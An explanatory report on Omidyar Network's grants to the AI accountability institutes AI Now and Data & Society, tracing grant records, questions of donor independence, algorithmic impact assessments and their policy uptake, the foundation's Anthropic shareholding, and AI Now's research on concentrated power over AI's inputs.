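# Omidyar Network's grants to AI accountability research groups, including AI Now and Data & Society

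## The funder, the two institutes and the records of the grants

Omidyar Network is an American philanthropic organisation that Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay, and his wife Pam set up in 2004. It has funded many groups, including Data & Society and the AI Now Institute, two research institutes in New York that study how automated systems affect people and how much power the companies behind those systems hold. Groups like these have received money from Omidyar Network itself, from Luminate, a foundation that split off from it in 2018, and from pooled funds such as Humanity AI, which Omidyar Network joined in 2025. In a pooled fund, several foundations combine their money and grant it jointly. These three sources need to be described separately because Omidyar Network alone chose the recipients only when it made the grants itself.

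### Two chequebooks and a spin-off

Pierre Omidyar began with an ordinary foundation but later found that structure constraining, according to notes of a 2012 conversation published by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Omidyar Network now has two legal arms. Its private foundation, Omidyar Network Fund, makes grants to nonprofits for research, events, journalism and running costs. Its limited liability company can buy stakes in start-ups. Omidyar Network's *How We Invest* explains that the company can also fund nonprofits that are not public charities, such as "social welfare" organisations, which have more freedom to lobby under US tax law. Omidyar Network says it has made more than $1.12 billion in nonprofit grants and more than $739 million in for-profit investments across all subjects since 2004.

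The foundation's money came from the Pierre M. Omidyar Trust. Omidyar Network Fund's *Financial Statements* for 2025 show $413 million in assets at year-end and $23.5 million in new grants, down from $37.7 million in 2024. The foundation does not pay its officers, and related companies contribute the services it needs to operate, so the two arms are probably less separate in daily work than they are in law.

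Omidyar Network writes in *Who We Are* that it receives hundreds of uninvited grant requests a week and accepts none of them. Staff find recipients through their own research, existing grantees and other funders. Programme and policy staff lead decisions on individual grants, and an investment committee may review them, depending on the grant's size and type. The average grant in 2023 and 2024 was $205,000.

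Luminate grew out of Omidyar Network's governance and citizen engagement programme, which had put roughly $320 million into 240 groups over about a decade, according to Government Technology's *New Global Civic Tech Group Emerges from Omidyar Network*. Stephen King, Luminate's chief executive, explained the split in a 2019 interview with the philanthropy magazine Alliance. He said the programme had been built on the hope that technology would open governments to their citizens, and the events of 2016 had dampened that hope. King and the board, which included Pierre Omidyar, wanted a dedicated organisation that would resist the rollback of freedoms, give grantees more flexible help and speak more assertively in public. Luminate has its own foundation and company. The Omidyar Group, the umbrella for the Omidyars' ventures, lists it alongside Omidyar Network as a separate body with the same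 founders.

The grant records do not separate Luminate from Omidyar Network as clearly. Luminate's public grant database includes awards that its team made while it was still part of Omidyar Network. Data & Society lists Luminate as a funder for 2014, four years before Luminate existed, while Inside Philanthropy's *A New Think Tank on Data and Society*, a January 2015 report, named "Omidyar" among the institute's backers. Most likely, somebody later relabelled the old programme's grants with the new foundation's name. Money has also moved between the two since the split. In March 2023 Omidyar Network approved $7.5 million for Reset, which it described as a project of Luminate Projects Limited.

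### What the two institutes study

Both institutes study who is harmed by automated systems, who is answerable for the harm, and how they can be made to answer. This work can be called AI accountability research. For example, a court might buy software that scores how likely each defendant is to reoffend, and a judge might rely on the score when setting bail. A researcher would check whether the software wrongly gives high scores to Black defendants more often than to white ones. The researcher would then establish whether the judge, the court or the vendor must answer for a bad score, and what the defendant would need to contest it, perhaps notice that a score exists or access to the data behind it.

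Gershgorn (2017), in *The field of AI research is about to get way bigger*, also used discriminatory algorithms in criminal justice as the example when reporting AI Now's launch. Gershgorn added that almost no academic or corporate research on such effects existed. This was an overstatement, since Data & Society had been working for several years.

danah boyd (who writes the name in lower case), a Microsoft researcher known for work on young people and social media, founded Data & Society in 2013 with a gift from Microsoft. Research was under way by 2014: a grant in Sloan Foundation's *Data & Society Research Institute* record, numbered for that year, paid for a workshop on the social, cultural and ethical dimensions of big data. The remit has stayed wide. Data & Society's *About Us* describes the study of the social, political and economic implications of "data-centric technologies, automation,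 and AI", with policy work built on the findings.

AI Now started later and inside a university. Kate Crawford, then a principal researcher at Microsoft Research, and Meredith Whittaker, who had founded Google's Open Research group, launched it at New York University on 15 November 2017, according to NYU Tandon's *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launches*. *AI Now 2017 Report* (Crawford, Whittaker and colleagues, 2017) lists four initial research areas: how automation changes work, how biased systems exclude people, how AI affects basic rights, and whether it is safe to use in critical infrastructure. The AI Now Institute now says it targets commercial surveillance, the consolidation of power in very few companies and a lack of public accountability. It also says it looks for "actionable policy windows", which makes it the more openly political of the two.

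AI Now's legal position has changed twice. It became independent in mid-2022 but had no charitable status of its own, so a registered charity called Aspiration received and administered its money, an arrangement known as fiscal sponsorship. The tax authority recognised a new body, AI Now Institute Inc, as a charity in June 2025, according to Holdings' directory entry *Ai Now Institute Inc*. The changeover was still under way in November 2025, when the institute named Aspiration as its sponsor on its website but a grant approved that month, Ford Foundation's *General support for research on diagnosing the harms*, went directly to the new charity. A search for "AI Now" in the recipient column of tax returns would therefore miss most of the institute's history.

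### Where the grants appear

The fullest public record of the grants is Omidyar Network Fund's *Form 990-PF*, the tax return that every US private foundation must file each year. It lists the recipient, purpose and amount of each grant paid during the year. A second list covers grants approved for later payment. The form doesn't give the exact dates when grants were approved or paid, and it excludes spending by the company arm.

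The 2024 edition of the return also has an error in its list of future payments, where the recipients' names are misaligned by one row with the addresses and purposes. A $200,000 commitment for AI Now appears under the name of the Amalgamated Charitable Foundation, but with Aspiration's postal address. The row with Aspiration's name shows $100,000 of general support and the address of a different group in Brooklyn. A search for "Aspiration" would therefore find this row and miss the AI Now commitment.

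Omidyar Network also lists its current investments on its website, with the recipient, amount, region and approval date of each. The list has no columns for purpose, payment or which of the two arms paid. Its newest entry dates from March 2024, and older grants are on a separate page. One entry from June 2023 reads "AI Now, a project of Aspiration". Another, for $150,000 in November 2023, reads only "Aspiration". This doesn't establish that the grant was for AI Now, because a sponsor can host many projects and receive money for itself. Luminate's *Alumni* page also lists Aspiration as a former grantee.

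The recipients also list their funders. Data & Society does so by year, often with the term of the grant but never the amount. Omidyar Network appears there for 2022 to 2023 and again for 2024 to 2026. AI Now lists its current supporters without amounts or dates. For the earlier years, another useful source is the data on nonprofit grants that Omidyar Network committed to publishing quarterly from November 2016 in the format of the International Aid Transparency Initiative (IATI), a standard shared by development funders.

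No single record is enough, and adding the records together counts some grants twice. Omidyar Network approved $150,000 for Aspiration in November 2023, and the 2024 tax return lists a $150,000 payment to Aspiration for AI Now. These are almost certainly the same grant. The foundation approves a grant, signs an agreement and then sends the money, and these steps can fall in different years. Omidyar Network Fund's audited accounts record an unconditional grant as an expense once the agreement takes effect, whereas the tax return lists cash paid.

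Other recipients show the same pattern. EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, has a $250,000 approval in December 2023 and two payments of $125,000 in 2024. Adding the web list and the tax return together would give $500,000, which appears to count the same grant twice. This is inferred from the matching amounts, because neither record includes a grant number.

### Why a report cannot be credited to a grant

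Many of these awards are general operating support, which the recipient may spend on any of its charitable work, while a project grant is restricted to a named programme. King argued for unrestricted grants in the interview with Alliance, saying that nonprofits lose too much time writing duplicate reports for different donors and arguing over whether a grant may cover salaries.

General operating grants make results hard to trace. The 2024 tax return shows one to Data & Society, and the institute's list for that year has sixteen funders. Omidyar Network's money went into the same account as the other funders' money and paid for some mix of researchers, rent and accountants. A reader can't credit the grant with producing a particular report or rule out that it helped. Even a project grant leaves some doubt, because money for one study frees other money for the next.

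The tax return describes AI Now's grants differently, as support for the "project, AI Now". The project is the entire institute, which is called a project because Aspiration sponsors it. The AI Now Institute says its funding generally supports its broad goals and is "not earmarked to specific projects". In practice, these grants seem to work much like general operating support.

### Independence from donors

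Unrestricted grants help protect independence because the funder isn't paying for a particular study. Both institutes also publish commitments to independence. Data & Society says on its *Our Supporters* page that it accepts no funding that would affect its ability to work free of external interference. Its *Statement on Organizational Independence and Gift Acceptance* (2023) acknowledges that relying on donations carries risks to the integrity of the work. Since January 2020 the institute has vetted each potential donor's ethics, other beneficiaries and conditions. It refuses gifts from donors it cannot identify, but it will keep a donor's name from the public, and "Anonymous" appears on its funder list in several years.

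AI Now takes no money from corporations, including the technology companies it studies. Data & Society has no blanket rule against corporate money. Its last grant from Microsoft came in 2017, but its funders for 2024 include the Notre Dame-IBM Tech Ethics Lab. Omidyar Network says that its grantees have complete control of their programmes and autonomy in their public statements.

These commitments all concern instructions, but a recipient hoping for renewal may adapt without being told to. A director who needs the next grant can drop an awkward project before anyone at the foundation hears of it. Omidyar Network's funding creates the conditions for this, because its grants to Data & Society ran for short terms and an institute that loses favour cannot apply through an open competition. Having many funders helps, but perhaps less than a list of sixteen suggests. King named four foundations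 that have funded Data & Society (Open Society, Hewlett, MacArthur and Ford) as among the very few donors active in governance work, and said that they knew one another's priorities.

A funder's choice of groups matters at least as much as any pressure it puts on them. Omidyar Network's policy priorities include curbing the "outsized power and influence of big tech", which is close to AI Now's mission. A funder that invites only the groups it wants will tend to invite those that already agree with it, so their agreement after a grant is not evidence that they gave in to pressure.

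The funder's investment in AI is a better test, because its interests there diverge from the grantee's mission. In 2024 Omidyar Network led a group of philanthropies that invested in Anthropic, a leading AI company. AI Now's rule against corporate donors does not cover a foundation whose sister company invests in AI. In November 2026 AI Now published a guest report by Maroussia Lévesque on the corporate structure of AI companies and their accountability to their missions. That subject is closely related to the investment, so it was not off limits. Published commitments cannot show whether the prospect of grant renewal has softened anything else, so the objection is a reason for caution rather than a finding.

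### Tracing research into policy

Omidyar Network does not claim sole credit for change. It says that it measures "contribution", meaning progress that it shares with others. The foundation also reported in its 2024 tax return that it had made no attempt to influence legislation. Any path from its grants to a law therefore runs through what the recipients did, and it has two links, from the money to the research and from the research to the decision. General operating support blurs the first link. The second can sometimes be documented, and a policy trace is the document: evidence that ties a group's work to a public decision. Traces vary in strength, roughly in this order:

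1. An official text adopts the group's wording or proposal, or cites its work in support of a decision.
2. A public body appoints the group's staff or takes them on as advisers. AI Now's leaders, for example, received an invitation to advise the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency, in 2021.
3. The group testifies or submits comments, as AI Now's Aashna Agarwal did before the New York City Council in 2026. This proves access to the decision-makers, but they may have ignored what they heard.
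4. An official praises the group in general terms. Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, called Data & Society one of the organisations "you want at the table", without tying it to any decision.
5. A policy resembling the group's recommendation came later. On its own this is very weak, because several organisations were usually recommending similar things and the officials may have had the idea already.

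Even the evidence at the top of the list can mislead, because officials sometimes settle on a policy and then look for research to cite. A footnote can show that they found a study useful without showing that it changed their minds. Distinctive wording that appears first in a group's report and then in a statute is stronger evidence of influence, particularly if earlier drafts of the law lacked it.

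## 2014 to 2021: early grants and research on algorithmic harm

### Omidyar Network's first grants to Data & Society

Omidyar Network made at least two grants to Data & Society before Luminate existed, one in 2014 and another for 2016 to 2018. Both almost certainly came from the governance programme that later became Luminate. Data & Society now lists them under Luminate's name and doesn't give the amounts.

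In December 2014, Omidyar Network announced up to $9.7 million for 15 transparency and accountability groups (Omidyar Network, 2014). Data & Society was not one of them, so its 2014 grant was a separate award.

Among other funders, the MacArthur Foundation had given the institute two grants worth about $1.2 million by January 2015, Inside Philanthropy reported. The Ford Foundation gave $50,000 in July 2014 and another $100,000 that November. It is unclear whether Omidyar Network was a major or minor backer.

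The purpose of the two grants is also unclear, but the programme's focus was moving closer to Data & Society's. In *Upholding our data & digital rights*, an essay for Luminate, Martin Tisné recalled that the team worked on open data until 2014, when it added privacy after Edward Snowden's disclosures about government surveillance. He wrote that it added public scrutiny of automated decisions in 2016, the year the second grant to Data & Society began.

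From 2019 the grants were Luminate's own. Data & Society lists one for 2019 and another for 2019 to 2021.

### An unconfirmed $1.5 million for AI Now

Civic Tech Field Guide, an online directory, lists a $1.5 million grant from Luminate to AI Now, dated 1 January 2017. The grant is unconfirmed, and the directory gives no source for it. The date is unlikely to be exact, because the AI Now Institute opened that November and Luminate almost a year after that. The grant may have been made at some other time in 2017, in which case the money would have come from Omidyar Network. The directory lists the grant twice, but the second entry is probably a duplicate.

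The sum is plausible. Luminate's *Data & Digital Rights*, a strategic plan for 2018 to 2022, reports $48 million spent in this field and 36 nonprofits supported between 2014 and 2018, or about $1.3 million each if nonprofits received all of it. In tax returns, grants to AI Now are likely to be listed under New York University, which housed it until 2022. The Ford Foundation names the university as the recipient of two $250,000 grants for AI Now, one in October 2017 for a civil rights post and one in August 2019 for policy research.

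### The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund

The best-documented money from these years reached AI Now and Data & Society through a pooled fund. In January 2017, Omidyar Network announced the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund, with $27 million in pledges (*MIT Media Lab and Harvard’s Berkman Klein Center to be anchor institutions*, 2017). Omidyar Network and LinkedIn founder Reid Hoffman each pledged $10 million, the Knight Foundation $5 million, and the Hewlett Foundation and investor Jim Pallotta $1 million each.

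The funders hired evaluators when the money was running out. In *Ethics and governance of AI evaluation report*, Etulain, Barry and Horváth (2022) put the total raised at $26 million, excluding Pallotta's pledge, and credited Omidyar Network's $10 million to Luminate. Data & Society's list makes the same substitution, but for the $10 million, the 2017 announcement shows that Omidyar Network made the pledge.

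The first awards, worth $7.6 million, came on 10 July 2017. Omidyar Network (2017) reported that $5.9 million went to the anchor institutions, the MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, and that seven other groups shared $1.7 million. AI Now was to study bias, data collection and healthcare as AI entered critical infrastructure. Data & Society was to study the human labour in supposedly intelligent systems and why it often goes unseen.

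Over the Fund's life, AI Now received $662,000 and Data & Society $200,000, according to Etulain and colleagues. Together that is less than 4% of the $23.3 million awarded, while the anchor institutions received 62%. Omidyar Network supplied about 38% of the money raised, so a proportional split would attribute roughly $330,000 of the two institutes' funding to it. That figure is only a rough indication of size, because Omidyar Network shared control of the Fund with the other donors and the anchor institutions, and nobody earmarked its money for either group.

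The people involved knew one another well. The Media Lab hosted AI Now's public symposium on the day of the first awards, and Data & Society's *Annual Report 2017–2018* lists the lab's director, Joi Ito, as an adviser. Etulain and colleagues found that the Fund wanted to move fast, so it chose most recipients other than the anchor institutions through the networks of its director and the anchors. Its only open call, in 2019, was on AI and the news. Groups outside those networks had little chance of an award, though none of this is improper.

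Data & Society (2017) hoped its studies of human labour would help regulators and designers. One study followed Sepsis Watch, a tool at Duke University's hospital that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Repairing Innovation* (2020), by Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins, describes how nurses made the tool useful. The nurses interpreted its scores, telephoned busy doctors and found tactful ways to raise a warning, work that a test of the software's accuracy alone would have missed.

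Data & Society also lists the Fund as a supporter in 2024, two years after the end date the evaluators gave. By 2022 the Fund had raised over $2 million more than it had awarded, so the 2024 support may have come from leftover money.

### How an algorithmic impact assessment works

AI Now's share helped pay for work on the main policy idea of the period, the algorithmic impact assessment, which is a documented review of whom an automated system may affect and how, made before or during its use. Etulain and colleagues list this work among the activities under AI Now's grant, so the link between the money and the research is unusually clear. However, the grant came from the pooled fund, and AI Now had other donors at the time.

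In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, which AI Now published in April 2018, Dillon Reisman, Jason Schultz and colleagues adapted an idea from environmental law for public agencies. Environmental law requires a government to study the likely effects of a dam or a road before building it. At the time, governments were buying software to help decide who received benefits, bail or a police visit, often without telling the people concerned.

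In 2016, for example, Arkansas began using software to set the weekly hours of home care that disabled people received through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Nurses had previously set the hours using their own judgement. *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (2018), by Colin Lecher, describes Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and whose care fell from 56 hours a week to 32. A lawsuit revealed that the software handled cerebral palsy wrongly, an error that affected hundreds of people and reduced hours for most of them.

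AI Now's framework has five parts. Applied to a system like this one, they would work roughly as follows:

1. Disclosure. Before buying the software, the agency tells the public that it plans to let a formula set care hours. It explains what the system is for and publishes its definition of an automated decision system, so that it cannot quietly leave some software out.
2. Self-assessment. The agency examines who might lose out and how it would respond. It could run past cases through the formula and compare the results with the nurses' decisions. A sharp fall for everyone with cerebral palsy would be a reason to look for an error.
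3. Access for outside researchers. Independent experts can examine the system, both before its launch and over time. They might find the coding mistake that the agency and its supplier had missed. The framework treats a supplier's objection to such review as a warning sign.
4. Public comment. Patients, carers and lawyers respond to what the agency has published. Somebody who needs help to get out of bed may notice that the formula ignores a task that takes an hour each morning.
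5. A way to challenge decisions. If the agency skips the assessment, does it badly or ignores a harm it has found, people can take the matter to an oversight body or a court. This comes on top of a patient's ordinary right to appeal over their own hours.

In May 2018 a state judge struck down the rule behind the Arkansas system because the state had not given the public proper notice of the change. The lawsuit forced a public examination of the formula, but only after people had lived with the cuts for two years. The framework would have required that examination before the purchase.

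The framework also has an obvious weakness, because an agency that wants the software, perhaps to save money, writes the first account of its dangers. The other four parts are meant to correct that account, but they depend on researchers and patients having the time and expertise to do so. A large university might study a well-known policing tool without pay, but it is less likely to study a care formula used in a small state.

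AI Now soon extended its demands from agencies to companies. In *AI Now Report 2018*, Meredith Whittaker, Kate Crawford and colleagues addressed what they called an "accountability gap" in AI. They recommended stronger sector-by-sector oversight and protection for whistleblowers, among other measures, according to MacArthur Foundation's *AI report recommends stronger ethical safeguards*. Whittaker still worked at Google at the time and Crawford at Microsoft, so both were proposing rules for their own employers.

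### When the impacts measured are not the harms

By 2021 several governments had proposed or adopted impact assessments, and Data & Society examined what would make them more than a formality. In *Assembling Accountability* (2021), Emanuel Moss, Elizabeth Anne Watkins and colleagues compared assessments in other fields, including the environment, privacy and human rights. They defined accountability as a relationship in which someone must explain their conduct to someone else, who can question them, judge the answer and impose consequences. By that definition, a company is not accountable if it only fills in a form and files it away.

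They identified ten components that every assessment regime needs:

- a source of legitimacy, such as a statute, that gives the regime its force
- an actor who must answer and a forum that can judge the answer
- an event that sets off the assessment, such as a purchase
- a time frame, including whether assessment continues after launch
- public access to the findings
- public consultation, especially with the people affected
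- a method for carrying out the assessment
- assessors, who may work for the developer or independently
- impacts, meaning the effects that the assessors will measure
- harms and redress, meaning what people suffer and how they can obtain a remedy

This account separates impact from harm because an impact is something that assessors have agreed to measure, and it stands in for a harm that may be much harder to measure. In the home-care case, the agency might choose the average change in weekly hours as its impact. If some patients gained hours they barely needed while others lost the help they relied on to eat and went hungry, the average could stay the same, and the assessment would record no impact.

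The risk grows when the organisation under assessment chooses the measures, because it will tend to choose those it can collect easily and do well on. Moss, Watkins and colleagues wanted affected communities to help decide what counts as an impact. Their diagnosis is persuasive, but communities disagree, and an agency still has to choose what to measure. The ten components are good for finding gaps in a proposed law, but its drafters can't use them to determine which measure is right.

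### New York City's task force

New York City was an early test of whether a government would open its systems to this kind of scrutiny. In 2017, council member James Vacca proposed a bill that would have made agencies publish the source code of systems they used to make decisions about people. The council weakened the bill, and the final law, passed in December 2017, instead created a task force to recommend rules. AI Now published its framework four months later, so the law cannot have been based on it.

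AI Now gained a seat on the task force in 2018, when Whittaker joined. This is fairly strong evidence of the group's influence, though it does not show that officials took its advice. The task force's November 2019 report recommended more public discussion and a central office to oversee automated decisions, but it did not list the systems in use.

The next month, AI Now published *Confronting Black Boxes*, a shadow report edited by Rashida Richardson. It argued that the city had wasted the opportunity by withholding basic information about its systems from its own task force. AI Now was a member of the task force, so it had an interest in explaining why the group had achieved so little. But two other members, Solon Barocas and Julia Stoyanovich, had made a similar complaint to the council that April.

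The task force no longer exists. A 2022 law requires city agencies to report each year on the algorithmic tools they have used, and another law requires bias audits of some hiring software. The reporting requirement resembles the disclosure part of AI Now's framework but lacks its provisions for outside research and a right to challenge. This resemblance is weak evidence that the framework influenced the law, because many groups wanted more disclosure and Vacca's original bill, which predated the framework, went further.

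### Canada's directive

Canada went much further. Its Treasury Board, which sets management rules for federal departments, issued a Directive on Automated Decision-Making that took effect in April 2019. Departments must complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment before using an automated decision system. It covers topics such as the kind of decision, the data and the people affected, and the answers determine which of four levels the system falls under. Low-level systems face few extra requirements, while at the two highest levels a person must make the final decision.

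Departments must also publish the results and tell people how to contest a decision. The directive requires expert review of higher-level systems, but it has no general public comment period and gives outside researchers no standing right of access. It applies only to the federal government, and the provinces run home care, so it would probably not cover a Canadian version of the Arkansas formula.

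The directive remains in force in 2026. The Treasury Board updated it in June 2025 and gave departments until June 2026 to make their older systems meet the new requirements.

This is the period's clearest sign of influence on policy, since an official text adopted both the name and the basic method. The evidence that Canada took them from AI Now is weaker. Etulain and colleagues attribute the account to AI Now, which told the Fund that Canada had proposed mandatory assessments while drafting the rule. Grant recipients have an incentive to report such successes to their funders. Canada could also have drawn on other sources. The Treasury Board already required privacy impact assessments, and Andrew Selbst, then a researcher at Data & Society, had proposed "algorithmic impact statements" for police technology in 2017. AI Now probably helped to shape the directive, but showing how much would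 require an early draft or a statement from the officials who wrote it.

The evaluation's other examples call for the same caution, because they show that the groups reached officials and got their attention, but not that policy changed. AI Now discussed impact assessments with Dutch policymakers and took part in a briefing for the Congressional Black Caucus. The British government cited Data & Society's work in its response to a House of Lords committee on AI. The evaluators acknowledged that most of their examples of informing officials were "offered or inferred, rather than explicitly measured". Only eight of the 37 recipients they surveyed replied.

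### Bills in the US Congress

In April 2019, Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker and Representative Yvette Clarke introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would have extended impact assessments to private companies. It covered firms with more than $50 million in annual revenue or data on more than a million people, and the Federal Trade Commission would have written and enforced the detailed rules. Companies could decide whether to publish their assessments. This removed most of the benefit of AI Now's version, because patients and researchers cannot correct an assessment they have not seen.

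The sponsors introduced a fuller version in 2022, which would have required companies to send summaries to the commission and created a public repository with some of the information. They introduced further versions in 2023 and 2025. None of the first three versions became law, and the fourth will lapse in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. The bills share a central idea with AI Now's framework, but environmental and privacy law had long used the same idea, so the bills are very weak evidence of AI Now's influence.

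## 2022 to 2024: direct grants and research on the power of AI companies

### Direct grants to the two institutes

From December 2022, Omidyar Network approved grants to both institutes in its own name:

| Recipient | Amount | Stage and date | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data & Society | $250,000 | Approval, December 2022 | None listed |
| Data & Society | $300,000 | Payment, 2024 | General operating support |
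| AI Now, through Aspiration | $100,000 | Approval, June 2023 | None listed |
| AI Now, through Aspiration | $150,000 | Payment, 2024 | Support for AI Now |
| AI Now, through Aspiration | $200,000 | Commitment for later payment, end of 2024 | Support for AI Now |

The table counts the November 2023 approval for Aspiration on Omidyar Network's online grant list and the $150,000 payment in Omidyar Network Fund's 2024 tax return as one grant. This brings direct grants to $450,000 for AI Now and $550,000 for Data & Society. If these were two separate grants, both for AI Now, its total would be $600,000.

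It is unclear when AI Now received the $200,000. Omidyar Network Fund owed its grantees $2.86 million at the end of 2024 and exactly $200,000 a year later. The AI Now grant was the only single commitment of that size on the 2024 list, so it may be what was still unpaid, perhaps because the institute was moving from Aspiration to its own charity. The balance could also be a newer grant to another grantee.

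These grants were a small part of the foundation's budget. It paid out $38.06 million in 2024, of which Data & Society received about 0.8% and AI Now about 0.4%. Another $300,000 went to the Distributed AI Research Institute, which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded after leaving Google in a dispute over a paper on the risks of language models. AI Forensics, a European nonprofit that investigates the algorithms of large platforms, received $150,000 for an auditing project. Together, the four groups received about 2.4% of the total. Partnership on AI, which Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other technology companies founded, received $405,859, more than any of the four groups.

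The Ford Foundation was a larger backer of AI Now than Omidyar Network in these years. It approved $300,000 in March 2023 and added $275,000 in February 2024, for a term ending in March 2025. The $575,000 total is more than everything in the table for AI Now, including money AI Now had not yet received. Data & Society lists a separate grant from Luminate for 2022 to 2024.

### The $30 million for generative AI

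In December 2023, a year after the release of ChatGPT, Omidyar Network (2023) announced an initial $30 million for work on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and other material. It had three aims:

- to bring a wider range of people into the debate about generative AI and the design of its products
- to promote competition and alternatives to the dominant companies, while balancing regulation with innovation
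- to build coalitions and policies that help workers share in the gains from AI

AI Now came under the second aim. Its stated role was policy research on "meaningful oversight" and the concentration of power in the technology industry.

Some of the $30 million was for groups like AI Now, and some was for venture capital funds that back companies using generative AI in fields such as medical diagnosis and chip design. The total also seems to include money that had already been approved. One named partner, the AI testing group Humane Intelligence, thanked Omidyar Network for seed funding already in use, and the web list shows a $200,000 approval for that group in October. The November approval for Aspiration came 18 days before the announcement. If that approval was AI Now's share, it was 0.5% of the $30 million.

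Omidyar Network had commissioned focus groups from FGS Global, a communications firm, to help it choose projects. According to Axios' *Scoop*, participants wanted to prioritize immediate harms such as racial bias, deepfakes and the misuse of intellectual property over existential risk, the possibility that AI could cause human extinction or a comparable disaster.

There are good practical reasons for that ranking. People are already losing jobs, benefits or bail because of faulty systems, and researchers can find the victims, study what went wrong and test a remedy. Courts and regulators can often act under existing law. In March 2023, in reply to an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, Gebru and her co-authors argued that talk of hypothetical disasters diverts attention from what companies are doing now.

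On the other side, nobody could study an extinction afterwards and correct it, so a policy of waiting for victims would fail completely. Even a modest chance of extinction could outweigh many smaller harms. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives, including the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Focus groups are poorly suited to judging this question because participants are likely to name dangers they have met or read about.

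The disagreement is mainly about how likely a catastrophe is and whether work done now can make it less likely. Omidyar Network could defend its choice without settling that, because other donors, notably Open Philanthropy, were already funding research on catastrophic risk, and a funder with experience in civil rights and competition policy could reasonably specialise in those areas. The ranking is much harder to defend as a claim about which danger matters most.

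Omidyar Network also seems to have taken some interest in that larger argument. Its foundation's 2024 tax return lists $120,000 for an Aspen Institute project called "Beyond EA". "EA" probably stands for effective altruism, a movement whose donors have funded much of the work on existential risk.

### The Anthropic shares

On 1 April 2024, Omidyar Network (2024) announced that it had bought shares in Anthropic alongside the Ford Foundation and the Nathan Cummings Foundation. The shares came from the bankruptcy of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. According to the announcement, the purchase was just under 50,000 shares, which may be the total for all three buyers.

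It was almost certainly Omidyar Network's part alone. ImpactAlpha's *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat* reports that Omidyar Network, Ford and Nathan Cummings together bought just under 250,000 shares, paying $1.5 million, $5 million and $1 million respectively. At about $30 a share, Omidyar Network's $1.5 million would have bought about 50,000.

The company arm probably made the purchase, because Omidyar Network Fund's accounts record no purchases in 2024 in the category that would normally cover directly held shares in a private company.

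One objection to these grants is that Omidyar Network has a conflict of interest, because it now gains when Anthropic's value rises but funds researchers whose proposals could lower that value. AI Now wants regulators to restrict the ties between AI developers and the cloud companies that finance them, and Anthropic depends on such ties. The Ford Foundation, which also funds AI Now, bought a larger stake in Anthropic than Omidyar Network did, so at least two of AI Now's funders had the same conflict. Either could influence AI Now without giving it instructions.

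Omidyar Network defends the purchase by arguing that mission-minded shareholders can help Anthropic keep its commitments. It pointed to the company's long-term benefit trust, which chooses some of the directors and is meant to shield them from investor pressure. Omidyar Network's chief executive, Mike Kubzansky, told ImpactAlpha that the main request would be that workers have a voice when companies deploy AI. The foundations acknowledged that their names might give Anthropic a good reputation it didn't deserve, and each said it was prepared to sell if the company failed to live up to its values. ImpactAlpha disclosed that Omidyar Network and Ford had sponsored its projects and that Ford was also one of its investors.

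This reply deals with influence over Anthropic but not influence over grantees. Influence over Anthropic was always going to be slight, because the three buyers had no special agreement with the company and Amazon had put in $4 billion. The better defence is that $1.5 million was too small a sum for Omidyar Network to give it much reason to protect Anthropic from criticism. That defence has weakened because Anthropic's valuation has risen many times over since the purchase. A simple safeguard would be to keep the staff who manage the shares out of decisions on grants to Anthropic's critics.

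### Who controls the inputs to AI

AI Now set out its argument about corporate power in two reports in 2023. *Confronting Tech Power*, by Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, came out in April, before Omidyar Network's June grant, so that grant did not pay for it. *Computational Power and AI*, by Jai Vipra and West, followed in September, and the grant, Ford's money or both may have helped pay for it. This timing is consistent with Omidyar Network choosing a group whose views it already liked.

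The argument starts with what a company needs to build a large model, mainly specialised chips, huge amounts of data and skilled engineers. Nvidia designs most of the chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. Few developers can afford to buy enough chips, so most rent them from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, the three largest cloud companies.

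These companies also build AI products. Suppose a start-up wants to train a model that reads X-rays, and its cloud provider sells a similar product. The start-up must pay a competitor for the computing it needs. The provider can raise the price, serve its own teams first when chips are scarce, or offer cheap computing in exchange for a stake in the start-up. If the start-up has built its software around that provider's tools, switching will be slow and expensive.

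Data also gives an advantage to companies that already have a popular search engine or office suite, because they can observe how people use it, improve their models and attract still more users. *Confronting Tech Power* describes a political advantage as well, which is that the largest companies can argue that any restraint on them would help China.

If the problem is that one company controls an input and competes with its customers, regulators could separate the two businesses, for instance by barring cloud providers from developing their own models. Less drastic measures include stricter merger review, rules requiring providers to treat all customers alike, and technical standards that make switching easier. Limits on collecting personal data would shrink the data advantage and also protect privacy. Kak and West also wanted companies to show that their systems were safe before release,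 so that the public would not have to prove harm afterwards.

West wrote for the Ford Foundation that the September report had identified six regulators worldwide with open or recently completed investigations into concentration in AI's infrastructure. These investigations are evidence that officials shared the concern, although an investigation may find nothing unlawful.

Separation would also have drawbacks. Cloud companies have financed some of one another's strongest challengers, and a ban on such deals could leave a new developer without the money to compete. Large data centres are cheaper to run per chip, so prices might be higher in a market with many small providers.

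### The challenge from cheaper and open-weight models

The argument looked strongest when each new generation of models cost far more than the last. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to the best American systems. DeepSeek had reported spending under $6 million on the final training run of R1's base model, excluding earlier research and chip purchases. R1 was open-weight, meaning anyone could download its trained parameters, run it and adapt it. By late 2026 the best open-weight models were some months behind the leading closed ones, and the price of a given level of performance had fallen steeply.

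This counts against part of AI Now's case. The X-ray start-up no longer has to train a large model from scratch or pay whatever a closed developer charges. It can adapt an open-weight model and switch suppliers if one withdraws. Controlling chips and cloud services did not give a few American companies lasting control over who could build a capable model.

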